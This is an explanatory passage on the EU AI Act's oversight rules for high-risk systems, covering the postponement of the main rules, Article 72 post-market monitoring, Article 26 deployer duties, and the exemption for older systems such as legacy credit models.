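The European Union's AI Act is binding law and already bans some uses of AI, but its rules on monitoring and human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, and most of those rules do not apply yet. A few days before the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was a lack of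 technical standards. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that the high-risk rules need, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

Article 72, one of the two parts of the Act that matter most for systems that may go stale, covers *post-market monitoring*. It requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The postponement does not mention this article, so it formally applies already, but it will have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those rules takes effect, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

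Article 26, which is among the postponed rules, sets duties for *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. They must monitor a high-risk system, assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Of these frameworks, this comes closest to legally requiring that a system have an owner. But an outdated system may not be dangerous enough to trigger suspension, and Article 26 does not require deployers to decide regularly whether to keep using it.

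The Act also largely exempts older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender's old credit model could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as nobody redesigns it, even if the economy changes a great deal.
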